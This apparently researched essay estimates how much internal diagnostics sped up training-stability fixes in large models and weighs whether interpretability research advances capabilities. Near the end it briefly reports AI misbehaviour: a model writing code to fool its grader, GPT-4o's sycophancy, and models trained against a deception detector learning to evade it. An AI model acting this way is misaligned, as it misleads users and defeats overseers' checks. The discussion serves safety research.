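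Later in Marin's run, near step 190,000, the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there, which looked like another failure to recover. But the loss on validation text, which the model never trains on, did not move. The team concluded that the model was fine and the data had changed. Its program ordered the training examples with the formula $(ax+b) \bmod N$, where $x$ is the position in the queue and $N$ the number of examples. For some values of $a$, neighbouring positions draw on related text, so the data can change character partway through training. The team went back to step 160,000, switched to a better shuffling method and cleaned up its mathematics data, and the jump did not recur. Two ordinary loss curves were enough to diagnose the problem, and a remedy for unstable attention would not have fixed it.

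Inspection is hardest to replace when a known remedy is unavailable. Moonshot's engineers could not use QK normalization, so they built QK-Clip around the logits they had measured.

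## How much time and compute diagnosis saved

Few teams can study instability in large models, because each attempt to reproduce it takes a large run. In 2023 Wortsman and colleagues showed that small models fail in similar ways if the learning rate is high enough. Their experiments show how much compute each trial in a blind search takes, which we need to know to estimate how much diagnosis saves.

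### Learning-rate sensitivity

The group trained language models modelled on GPT-2, with a few million to 4.8 billion parameters. A standard run took 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens of web text. They trained each design at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, each about three times the one before, and plotted the final loss against the rate. The curve stays flat over a wide range of rates if the design is stable, and rises sharply at some rate if it is unstable.

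To reduce a curve to one number, they defined learning-rate sensitivity as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\in[a,b]}\Big[\min\big(\ell(\mathcal{A}(\eta)),\,\ell_0\big)-\ell^*\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(\eta)$ is the weights that training produces at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell$ is their loss on validation text, $\ell^*$ is the best loss at any rate between $a$ and $b$, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the seven rates. The minimum keeps a run whose loss has grown without limit from dominating the average.

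Their vocabulary had 32,101 tokens, so an untrained model has a loss of about 10.4. Suppose a design reaches losses of 3.2, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 at the four lowest learning rates and diverges at the other three. Its sensitivity is $(0.2+0+0+0.1+3\times7.4)/7$, or about 3.2. A fix that brings the loss at the three highest rates down to 3.2 cuts the sensitivity to about 0.13, even though the best loss is still 3.0.

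A design that learns nothing at any learning rate gets a perfect sensitivity score of zero, so the group recommends always checking the curves as well. Sensitivity also loses its meaning when a change alters what the learning rate does, so the group did not report it for a method that scales each learning rate by the size of the weights it applies to. The same objection probably applies to QuacK, which lowers the rates for the query and key weights as those weights grow. A blind searcher who looked only at sensitivity might keep a change that effectively just lowers the learning rate.

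### Results from small models

Without QK normalization, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3, the highest tested. Below the learning rate at which the plain model diverged, the curves with and without QK normalization were indistinguishable, which helps explain why comparisons at ordinary settings showed so little about this fix.

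The group also recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer. It rose sharply in two models that differed in size by a factor of about 1,000, and both diverged. The queries and keys grew longer, but the angles between them did not shrink. Output logits also drifted in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, becoming very negative towards the end of training. Z-loss prevented this drift.

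Wortsman and colleagues then used their measurements to predict a failure. They compared the largest attention logit at step 2,000 across model sizes and learning rates, and found that every run in which it exceeded 10,000 later diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve of this logit against model size. At a rate of 0.01, the curve passed 10,000 at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without QK normalization, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value. This is one successful prediction at one learning rate, but researchers have rarely tested an internal diagnostic by predicting the outcome in advance.

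They also looked for problems that nobody had documented. One involved the constant $\epsilon$ that Adam adds to $\sqrt{u}$ before dividing by the sum, which is 0.00000001 by default. The typical gradient in a feed-forward layer shrank as models grew and as the learning rate rose. In the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a rate of 0.3, it fell to about the size of $\epsilon$, which halves the update. Cutting $\epsilon$ by a factor of ten million improved the loss. A sweep over $\epsilon$ would have found the same improvement, but people rarely vary that setting, and this model was training without any obvious failure that would have prompted a sweep.

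### How much the method owed to inspection

A blind searcher could have obtained many of these results from the loss curves alone, including the ranking of QK normalization against other fixes and the finding that a longer warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training) reduces sensitivity. The curves would also have ruled out µParam, a method that adjusts learning rates and starting weights to model width, as a substitute for QK normalization. It kept the best learning rate constant across sizes but did not remove the need for QK normalization. The learning rate at which plain models diverge falls steadily with size, so a blind searcher could also have extrapolated it to the 4.8-billion-parameter model, though the prediction would have been rough because the tested learning rates were a factor of three apart.

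Plotting loss against learning rate did not require a diagnosis either. Wortsman and colleagues point out that µParam's inventors had already made such plots for several model sizes, to keep the best learning rate the same across them. *Stabilizing Transformer Training Through Consensus* (2026) used the same kind of test on text, DNA and protein data to argue for replacing attention.

But an earlier diagnosis guided the choice of proxy. Justin Gilmer proposed the plots for this project and ran the first experiments that reproduced the growth of attention logits in small models. He was also the lead author of the unpublished work that the developers of the 22-billion-parameter image model had relied on. The group could therefore compare the logits of small and large models and confirm that they had reproduced the same failure. A blind searcher would have seen the loss rise in both models and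 had to guess that the cause was the same.

That guess could easily be wrong, because a high enough learning rate breaks almost any network. When Kempner Institute researchers built a small model of failures in low-precision arithmetic, they chose settings well away from those that cause loss spikes even in 32-bit arithmetic, so that they could attribute spikes to the number format.

The small models also reproduce only slow divergence, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much diagnosis saved on loss spikes. *K2-Horizon* reports that spikes persisted late into training, and the K2 Team suspects this is because it held the learning rate at its peak throughout almost all its runs. Chen and colleagues tried treating the symptoms of fast spikes in their own small models. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes but made the models learn less well, and skipping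 the offending batches only postponed the spikes. Giving the normalization layers learned scales greatly reduced the spikes in five matched pairs of runs. Many modern language models already have such scales, so some laboratories avoided these spikes without diagnosing them.

The table shows the compute needed to test one candidate fix, assuming, as before, that an H100 processor sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second. Very small models use processors less efficiently, so the estimate in the first row is probably too low.

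| Test of one candidate | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seven learning rates, 100 million parameters, 13 billion tokens each | $5.5\times10^{19}$ | 38 |
| Seven learning rates, 1.2 billion parameters, 13 billion tokens each | $6.6\times10^{20}$ | 460 |
| Seven learning rates, 404 million parameters, 96 billion tokens each | $1.6\times10^{21}$ | 1,100 |
| 5,000 steps of an 8-billion-parameter image model | $4.0\times10^{21}$ | 2,800 |

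The third row describes the test Chen and colleagues used to expose time bombs. It takes more than twice the compute of the test in the second row, although its model is a third of the size, because the failure appears only after long training. Wortsman and colleagues had found that halving or doubling the length of their runs hardly changed the sensitivity, but their models used z-loss by default.

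### When each remedy appeared

| Remedy | First published form | First diagnosis-led use at scale | Sweep-led finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | 2020, for translation | 2021 in *Swin Transformer V2*, 2023 in ViT-22B | None that introduced it, but learning-rate tests ranked it highly in 2023 and 2024 |
| Z-loss | 2014, for faster translation | 2022 in PaLM, probably | 2026, in Marin's tests of removing one component at a time |
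| Soft-capping | 2016, for combinatorial problems | 2024 in Gemma 2, on a second-hand account | 2024, in the learning-rate test by Rybakov and colleagues |
| Gated attention | 2023, for conversion to 8 bits | None before the sweep | 2025, by the Qwen team |
| QK-Clip | 2025 | 2025 in Kimi K2 | None |

All four original remedies were published before anyone showed that they could stabilize a large language model. The gaps between the first two columns, which reach eight years for z-loss and soft-capping, don't measure how long people searched, because for most of that time nobody had a failing model that needed the formula.

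Of the sweeps in the last column, only the Qwen team's came before any diagnosis-led use of the remedy in large models. The others tested fixes that the researchers already knew about. For example, Chen and colleagues report that removing z-loss from Marin's latest recipe made the results substantially worse. A sweep can therefore confirm the value of z-loss when the rest of the recipe depends on it, but Marin's developers had already used z-loss in their 32-billion-parameter model.

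### Estimates of the delay

The delay is the extra time the blind laboratory in the earlier thought experiment would have needed to complete a full-size run with a fix it trusted. Nobody can measure this, so the figures below are judgements, and the width of each range matters more than its midpoint.

The low estimates are for a laboratory that reads widely, has many processors, and already tests small models at high learning rates. The middle estimates are for one that first treats the symptoms, as Marin's team did, and turns to stress tests after that fails. The high estimates are for one that settles for a workaround until another laboratory publishes a convincing result.

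| Remedy | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | 2 weeks | 4 months | 2 years |
| Z-loss | None | 2 months | 1 year |
| Soft-capping | None | None | 3 months |
| Gated attention | None | None | 6 months |
| QK-Clip | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year |

For QK normalization, the low estimate covers running the candidates in parallel, including cosine attention from *Swin Transformer V2*, and checking the best one at one intermediate size. The middle estimate adds time for failed repairs, building a stress test, and checks at several sizes. The high estimate is based on two episodes. Developers of large image models lowered the learning rate for about two years before the ViT-22B team (Dehghani and colleagues) offered an alternative, and Marin's team adopted QK normalization more than two years after that. Neither is a clean comparison, because the earlier image models were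 small enough to tolerate a lower learning rate, and Marin's team knew about the fix all along.

The estimated delay is shorter for z-loss because a laboratory searching blindly could have used many other fixes. Chen and colleagues found that z-loss, centering the token vectors, and their own remedy, training the output layer with an older optimizer, all suppress the same rounding error. Doing the output layer's arithmetic in 32 bits also works, and an engineer could try that without knowing anything about the logits. Most of the remaining delay comes from failures that appear late in training, because the laboratory has to wait for each one.

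Soft-capping was never essential, because QK normalization stabilized training equally well and gave better scores in the test by Rybakov and colleagues. The high estimate for soft-capping applies to a laboratory that could not use QK normalization. The high estimate for gated attention allows for the possibility that published measurements of attention sinks gave the Qwen team the idea of gating each head's output. Another group published a gate on softmax attention in the same year, so a longer estimated delay is hard to justify.

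QK-Clip has the highest middle estimate. Moonshot needed a fix that worked with both Muon and latent attention, and its indirect fixes had all failed. The low estimate applies if a laboratory searching blindly would have given up either Muon or latent attention. QuacK appeared in the same year and works with both, but it relied on other people's measurements, so it sets only a loose limit on the delay.

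The delays can't simply be added up, because a lab that has QK normalization doesn't need soft-capping, and one that has neither might adopt gating sooner.

### Estimates of the compute

In the earlier model, a diagnostic that raises a trial's chance of success from $p$ to $q$ saves an average of $c(1/p-1/q)$, minus the time or compute used for measuring, where $c$ is the time or compute that one trial takes. One half is a rough estimate for $q$, since five of the nine changes that Rybakov and colleagues tested let the model train at a learning rate of 0.04 or more, while the unmodified model diverged at 0.008. But four of those five involve normalizing queries and keys, so one half probably overstates the chance of success with diagnosis.

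The chance of success without a diagnosis is much less certain. The middle estimate uses 1 in 35, the rate at which Karpathy's agent found improvements, although those were small gains in speed and not cures for a specific failure. For QK normalization, the three sets of assumptions give:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Seven rates, 100 million parameters | Seven rates, 1.2 billion parameters | 5,000 steps at 8 billion parameters |
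| H100 hours per trial ($c$) | 38 | 460 | 2,800 |
| Chance of success when blind ($p$) | 1/10 | 1/35 | 1/100 |
| Blind search, H100 hours | 380 | 16,000 | 280,000 |
| Search after diagnosis, H100 hours | 76 | 920 | 5,600 |
| Saving, H100 hours | 300 | 15,000 | 270,000 |
| Saving as a share of the ViT-22B run | 0.1% | 6% | 100% |

Diagnosis therefore saved between almost nothing and a full extra training run. The saving depends as much on the size of each trial as on the odds. The high estimate assumes a laboratory that doesn't trust small models and repeats every test at the size where the failure first appeared.

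Even the high estimate is only about a month of processor time. Dehghani and colleagues trained ViT-22B on 1,024 chips, which took about 29 days at their reported speed. The middle estimate of 15,000 hours would have occupied an equivalent cluster for less than two days. In the middle estimate of a four-month delay, people would have spent nearly all of the time guessing at causes, building tests and waiting for results they could trust.

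A wrong choice at full size also wastes compute. In the earlier example, knowing the mechanism cuts the failure rate of full-size runs from a half to a quarter, so a laboratory searching blindly would need two-thirds of an extra attempt on average. Google's 8-billion-parameter model began to fail within 2,000 steps. If a full-size model failed as quickly, an abandoned attempt would waste about 1% of a 177,000-step run, and the extra attempts would waste less than that on average. If the model failed 90% of the way through and nobody could rescue it, the average waste would rise to about 60% of a run. Teams can often waste less by returning to a checkpoint, and Marin's team even changed the architecture halfway through and kept the weights.

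The estimated savings differ for the other remedies. For z-loss, diagnosis saves about 9,000 H100 hours, or 0.4% of the compute for Kimi K2, assuming the longer test with 404-million-parameter models and a 1-in-10 chance of success because so many changes work. For gated attention, eight of the Qwen team's 11 gates were useful, so even a perfect diagnostic could save a laboratory that had decided to try gates only 0.4 of a trial, or about 1,600 hours. For soft-capping, diagnosis saves nothing if QK normalization is available.

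The saving from QK-Clip may be the largest, because the failure did not occur in Moonshot's 16-billion-parameter model. Kimi K2's logits first passed the threshold after about 7,000 of 220,000 steps, so a test at that scale takes at least 3% of the full run, or 67,000 H100 hours. If one idea in six works, which is plausible given that Moonshot's four indirect remedies all failed, six tests would use about a fifth of the compute for Kimi K2. A laboratory searching blindly would probably need longer tests, because it would have to wait for the gradients to spike instead of watching the logits climb.

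### Gaps in the record

Researchers order their papers to make sense to readers, which tends to make diagnosis look more useful than it was. The ViT-22B paper describes huge attention logits first and then the normalization that solved the problem. The work may have happened in that order, but the main account of the diagnosis is the paper by Gilmer's group, which Wortsman and colleagues still listed as "to appear" later in 2023. If Gilmer's group tried normalization first and plotted the logits afterward to explain why it worked, diagnosis saved little searching, though it still gave the team a reason to trust the fix at full size.

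Large companies also keep much of their work private. One of them may have found QK normalization in a sweep before 2020, or measured exploding logits and fixed them some other way. A private discovery by blind search would show that $p$ was higher than the middle estimate assumes, but it would not have shortened anyone else's delay unless it reached other laboratories through staff or rumours.

Missing records of failed sweeps push the estimates the other way. If a team published a sweep of 15 variants after discarding 60 in earlier tests, the true success rate is much lower than the paper implies, and diagnosis would have saved more. However, failed diagnoses are just as easy to leave out. Rybakov and colleagues did report one, in which normalizing two of the three layers that their measurements had singled out made no difference to stability. Teams that plot activations for a month and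 learn nothing rarely write a paper about it, so the value of one half for $q$ is probably too high as well.

The choice of cases also affects the result. QK normalization and the other fixes in this comparison are well known because they worked and people could explain why. A fix that stabilizes training for reasons nobody understands may spread through copied code without a paper, so it would never appear here.

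### Evidence from other algorithmic advances

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides an independent check on the estimates of compute per trial. It estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. If stability fixes are similar, many groups had enough compute for blind search, and the low and middle estimates are more believable than the high one.

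None of the four remedies is on Barnett's list, but the Qwen team's main comparison of gates used about $9.1\times10^{22}$ operations, more than all but seven of the 36 entries. Part of the difference is that Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, while the Qwen team was retesting an idea that others had published in a smaller form. If Barnett had counted Henry's translation models and not the later work at Google, QK normalization would look like one of the entries that used the least compute.

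Barnett acknowledges that validation at scale often takes far more compute than the first paper, and that the totals leave out unsuccessful experiments. The figures are therefore a lower limit on the compute researchers used, though they may have needed less, since most had no reason to economize. Among methods that required real training runs, the compute behind each innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the compute for a single trial grows at the same rate, both it and the amount a diagnostic can save rise about sixteenfold in three years.

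Research on how gains depend on scale gives more reason to doubt the low estimate. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) retested well-known improvements on small models and found that they accounted for less than a factor of 10. It credits most of the rest to advances whose benefit grows with compute, above all the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. A transformer was about 8 times as efficient as a recurrent network at the loosest loss target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one.

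A laboratory searching blindly and only at small scale would undervalue advances of this kind. In the same experiments, however, changes made to the transformer since 2017, including the type and position of the normalization layers, gave about the same gain at every size tested, so a small-scale search would be less likely to undervalue them. This is weak evidence about stability fixes, because the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and QK normalization was not among the changes.

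*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several published changes in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and some useful methods failed at the smaller size. There, multi-query attention, which shares keys and values among heads to speed up text generation, needed about 1.5 times the compute of the plain model to reach the same loss. Sparse attention, which lets each token attend to only some of the others, needed almost twice the compute of the plain model. In the larger model, both needed close to the same compute as the plain model. A sweep at 50 million parameters would have rejected both methods, but neither is mainly meant to lower the loss on short texts, so a sweep that tested speed or long texts would have rated them higher.

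The learning-rate test addresses this problem by making a scale-dependent failure appear in a small model. The low and middle estimates both assume that a laboratory would think of the test and trust its result. Wortsman and colleagues had measurements from both ends of the size range to justify that trust. Without such measurements, a cautious team would have repeated at least some of its trials at larger sizes. The likely saving for QK normalization is therefore above the middle estimate of 15,000 hours, but well short of a full extra run unless the team trusted nothing below 8 billion parameters.

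## What the cases imply for interpretability's contribution to capabilities

A capability spillover is a gain in general AI ability that results from research done for another purpose, such as safety. The stability remedies look like a good test of whether interpretability produces one, because engineers did look inside failing networks and several of the remedies did spread to leading models. The argument from these cases to a general worry about interpretability has four steps:

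1. The stability fixes made AI systems more capable.
2. Engineers needed internal diagnostics to get the fixes when they did.
3. Those diagnostics are interpretability research, or come from it.
4. So further interpretability research will make AI systems more capable.

### Whether stable training is a capability gain

At ordinary learning rates, QK normalization and z-loss mostly left scores unchanged, and laboratories without them had workarounds. A sceptic can therefore argue that the fixes make training cheaper and less likely to fail without giving a model any ability it would otherwise lack.

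But a laboratory with a fixed budget can spend what it saves on a larger model or more text. The size of the gain is easier to judge as time. If a fix saves a share $s$ of the compute for a run, and the laboratory's effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the fix is worth

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-s)}{\ln g}$$

years of growth. With $g = 3$, a saving of 10% is worth about five weeks, and a saving of a third is worth a little over four months. The laboratory keeps this lead only as long as its runs would otherwise have failed in the same way. QK normalization might have saved Meta little, for example, since its Llama 3 models apparently trained without it. It would be worth much more to a team that trains close to the point of divergence.

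Stable training is therefore a real capability gain, but a modest one for most teams.

### Whether the fixes depended on looking inside

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, argues that researchers mostly use interpretability to explain a phenomenon after somebody has already found it. One of its examples is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Language models gain this ability rather suddenly during training. According to the post, researchers discovered this by tracking the loss and testing whether the model could copy a random series of tokens, and they learned from the model's internals only that the gain coincided with the appearance of the heads.

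The history of gated attention at Alibaba fits this description, and the formulas for QK normalization, z-loss and soft-capping existed before the diagnoses. The clearest exceptions are QK-Clip, whose rule depends on a measured logit, and Wortsman and colleagues' prediction of a divergence before it happened.

The record therefore supports the claim that diagnosis made some fixes available sooner, probably by months, and gave teams a reason to trust them in models too large for repeated trials. It does not show that most of the fixes needed diagnosis. It can still be argued that interpretability contributed to capabilities through these fixes, but the contribution is smaller than if they had needed it.

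### Who made the measurements

The teams that looked inside these networks were mostly trying to train or compress models.

| Team | What it measured | Its aim |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Liu and colleagues) | Activation sizes by layer, attention maps | Train a larger image model |
| Google (Djolonga and colleagues) | Attention logits and weights | Train a larger image model |
| Apple (Zhai and colleagues) | Entropy of the attention weights | Prevent training failures |
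| Qualcomm (Bondarenko and colleagues) | Outlier values, and the tokens that attracted attention | Store a model's numbers in 8 bits |
| Alibaba (Qiu and colleagues) | First-token attention, largest activations | Explain why a gate had won a sweep |
| Moonshot | Largest attention logit | Train a trillion-parameter model |

Most of these measurements are a maximum, an average or an entropy. An engineer can compute them without knowing anything about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts people can understand. None of the measurements required that field's own tools, such as the sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features that ideally each stand for one concept.

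The Qualcomm group came closest to interpretability in this sense, because it worked out what one attention head was doing and designed a gate to match. But the gates used in large models came from Alibaba's later sweep, where earlier findings about attention sinks may have influenced which changes were tested.

Whether the diagnostics count as interpretability depends on the definition. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) counts ad hoc studies of attention sinks and outlier values as interpretability work. A commenter on a 2023 LessWrong post proposed a similarly broad definition, which includes any way of predicting or describing a model's behaviour that goes beyond its inputs and outputs. The diagnostics were interpretability under these definitions, but they mostly weren't mechanistic interpretability.

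The conclusion has to use "interpretability" in the same sense as the evidence for it. If the term is broad, "further interpretability research" includes engineers plotting the logits of their own failing runs, which they will keep doing whatever safety researchers publish or safety funders support. The stability cases offer very little evidence about interpretability in the narrow sense, so anyone worried that mechanistic interpretability advances capabilities needs examples from that field.

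### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

The most discussed example is H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language model design from December 2022. It replaces much of attention, which compares every pair of tokens, with state space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length $N$, while H3's grows roughly as $N\log N$. Doubling the text from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens therefore quadruples attention's computation but multiplies H3's by only about 2.2.

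H3's designers wanted to replace attention, so they had to know what it could do that a state space model could not. One of their test tasks was associative recall, in which a model reads a list of pairs and then completes one of them. For example, after "a 2, c 4, b 3, a", the right answer is 2. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a September 2023 LessWrong post, quotes the H3 paper's sketch of a small attention model that solves this task. The designers wrote that Anthropic's research on induction heads inspired the sketch. The developers of Hyena, which builds on H3, also thanked researchers for work on the "mechanistic understanding of Transformers".

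Hyena's developers said they also evaluated designs on "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks". Interpretability thus gave them small tasks that distinguish good substitutes for attention from bad ones. A team could then run a blind search against those tasks, looking only at scores. Similarly, the learning-rate stress test uses only the loss but is credible partly because of inspection.

According to the post, H3 and Hyena would probably not bring forward advanced AI by much, and such designs were unlikely to become the state of the art. The post still presented them as a sign that better understanding leads to capability gains as well as safety. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He cited the "bitter lesson",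 Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in.

In the talk *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a hard version of the bitter lesson, "scale is all you need", from a soft one about the historical record of methods that rely on human knowledge. The hard version can't be right about stability, because scaling up made the runs fail. The soft version hardly applies, because QK normalization contains no human knowledge about language or images. A reader asked Chan's side of the discussion which added structures besides attention had survived scaling, and the answer included layer normalization, which Google's version of QK normalization uses.

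Potts makes a related point about positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens. Scaling up the early kind would not have produced today's long context windows. Researchers studied what the models had learned and found encodings that scaled better.

Chan's claim that nothing had lasted is also three years old. Since then, substitutes of the same general kind as H3, which need less compute, have replaced full attention in most of Qwen3.5's attention layers. This doesn't show that induction-head research influenced them, because reducing attention's compute was an obvious goal for anyone processing long texts. Someone would have to trace how the new layers were developed to find out.

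### Influence on how researchers think

Interpretability research could also improve capabilities without being cited. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (October 2024), the LessWrong user plex suggested that partly understanding a network would help laboratories notice inefficiencies inside it. The post compares interpretability to the American space programme, which the government may have funded so heavily partly because landing a rocket on a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a chosen city.

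The researcher Leo Gao answered that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. He also warned against relying on a paper that introduces a technique as the main evidence that the technique works. Narang and colleagues retested published transformer changes, and their disappointing results support his warning.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he would bet against Gao's claim. He argued that the work of Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who pioneered mechanistic interpretability, had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning and had probably improved many of their decisions. He compared Olah's work to a good linear algebra textbook, which surely helps machine learning research although nobody can point to a particular result that came from it. Gao thought the most important intuitions came from elsewhere,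 and asked for an example.

In a similar argument in 2023, two commenters discussed the odds that any of Olah's interpretability pieces would be among the ten works that good machine learning engineers most often mention as useful reading. One put the chance at about 20%. The other would take the bet at two to one in his favour, which makes sense only if he thought the chance was above a third. Their estimates were closer than their rhetoric suggested. A survey would measure only what engineers recommend, not how much faster they work because of it.

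The stability cases can't settle this either. A paper that reports that attention logits passed 50,000 doesn't explain why someone on the team thought to plot them. The habit of plotting internal values could come partly from Olah's work, or from engineers' ordinary practice of checking numbers when a program misbehaves.

Potts offers more direct examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus invented a method for attributing an image classifier's output to its parts, and used it to find a classifier that set a new standard on the ImageNet benchmark. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and BASED. Register tokens, extra tokens with no image content, improved vision transformers. They are closely related to gated attention, since both remove the network's need to use uninformative tokens, such as patches of background, for other purposes.

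These examples refute the claim that interpretability never leads to improvements. They don't show how long the improvements would have taken without it, which is the question Gao raises with the word "counterfactual". Potts also goes too far when he writes that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, since gated attention came out of a sweep.

### From past averages to the next project

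Past cases are also a limited guide to future research because they give at best an average effect per project, while a decision about funding or publishing depends on the effect of the next project.

Suppose that 100 interpretability projects have raised capabilities by 10 units in total, an average of 0.1 each. That record is consistent with the next project adding about 0.05 units, if the total grows with the square root of the number of projects, or about 0.2, if it grows with the square.

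For stability, the returns to internal diagnostics are probably falling. Later teams can read about what the first team to measure exploding logits learned, and the known remedies already cover the known failures. Agents have also reduced the human work in a blind search. A new combination of methods can still make diagnostics more valuable again, as Muon and latent attention did for Moonshot.

Several people expect mechanistic interpretability to contribute more to capabilities as it improves. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, the safety researchers Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argued that the field's usefulness for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, so the lack of past capability gains might only show that the tools were still too weak to help with either. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, gave much the same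 explanation in the debate that followed. Another contributor, Lucius, thought that proper safety work would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training, and expected this level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains.

Hobbhahn and Chan also pointed out that impact is heavy-tailed, so a few findings matter far more than the rest. A record with no large effects on capabilities is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If one finding in 200 had such an effect, there would still be a 61% chance that the first 100 findings included none.

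Stephen Casper, another contributor, argued that spillover may be smaller because many methods that make networks easier to understand, such as forcing information through a narrow bottleneck, also make them perform worse. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable.

The effect of an extra interpretability project on capabilities also depends on what its researchers would otherwise do. Gao expected better interpretability to help capabilities eventually, but was unsure whether it would ever help more than working on capabilities directly. Suppose an interpretability project advances capabilities a tenth as much as an ordinary machine learning project. A researcher who switches from ordinary machine learning then reduces capability progress by 0.9 of an ordinary project, while a physicist who would otherwise have stayed out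 of AI increases it by 0.1. In the 2023 debate, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne similarly argued that academics will publish something anyway, so it is better for them to publish interpretability work.

### What current tools add to reading the output

Interpretability tools have improved since 2023, but a recent test found that they added nothing to a simpler method. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE for finding and explaining odd behaviour in language models. It works in four stages:

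1. Run a model 30 times on each of a set of prompts.
2. Have another model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have an independent model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case the model Gemma made a coding error because a function's parameter names misled it, so renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers measured the effects of such edits, then asked a second agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also query the model's activations five times with one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) or an activation oracle (a model that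 answers questions about them).

None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model or any of the three families of predicting agents, even when the researchers tried to get the agents to use the tools better. Some readings helped, such as one in the Gemma case that correctly indicated that the model represented its task as generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum. Others missed the relevant information or misled the agent. The readings usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, and almost never indicated that one caused the other.

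This weakens the case that today's general-purpose tools will soon speed up capability research, but it doesn't apply well to unstable training. A transcript often contains the clue, but a loss curve doesn't show which layer is failing, so a diagnostic can add more in a failing run. The teams that diagnosed unstable runs also measured a quantity they already had reason to suspect, and some, including Zhai and colleagues, tested the cause by intervening. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend interventions to test causes.

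The researchers also warn that their test is a proxy. The behaviours they tested were mostly simple, while Anthropic's safety reports use these tools to study more sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool its grader. The researchers were Anthropic fellows and staff, so they had no obvious motive to make the tools look bad.

Each of the three tools had helped in earlier exercises, in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden problem and others had to find it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar exercise in which several teams found the planted problem and some made good use of interpretability. Planted problems may be easier to read from activations than the behaviour that ordinary training produces. The same doubt applies to Huang and colleagues' test, which used a planted rounding fault.

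### Using interpretability to steer training

Interpretability tools could affect capabilities more directly if developers used them to control training instead of only to explain finished models. In the 2023 debate, Nanda singled out the idea of combining interpretability with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. He expected the combination to improve both capabilities and safety and thought it was important to try, but he wondered whether training would break the interpretability methods and make the failures subtler.

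Hobbhahn and Chan called a version of this problem "leaking the alignment test set". If developers train a model against a detector for deception, the model may learn to avoid the kinds of deception the detector covers but remain capable of others.

Soft-capping is a small example of how a constraint can hide a problem, since the uncapped logits can keep growing. QK-Clip is less prone to this because it acts after the optimizer's step, and the loss never trains the weights to avoid the measurement.

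QK-Clip uses an internal diagnostic to steer training at every step. Hang and colleagues used a diagnostic less directly, when their measurement of first-token attention led them to add a gate. Both diagnostics are much simpler than the concepts that mechanistic interpretability researchers look for, and neither case shows that training against a measurement of a complex concept would work.

Other methods steer a model after training. One is activation addition, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. Commenters on the H3 post discussed it as a rare case of interpretability producing a new safety technique. Potts also credits causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to steps in an explanation, with better steering. Gao doubted in 2024 that steering with sparse autoencoders was more useful than other steering methods.

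Developers can also correct training without any of these tools. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and the company fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts writes that, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or activation that was responsible. The CHIVE researchers used the results of their prompt edits, without any readings of activations, to train two models to predict their own behaviour. Both models improved on a kind of question absent from the training data.

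### Publishing, funding and sharing tools

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended differential publishing, in which work with a high potential to advance capabilities would go first to a small circle of trusted people and the rest would go to forums, preprint servers and conferences. They considered foundational insights the riskiest because these can change how people design and train models. They saw less risk in methods that detect whether a model represents a given concept, or in finding another circuit.

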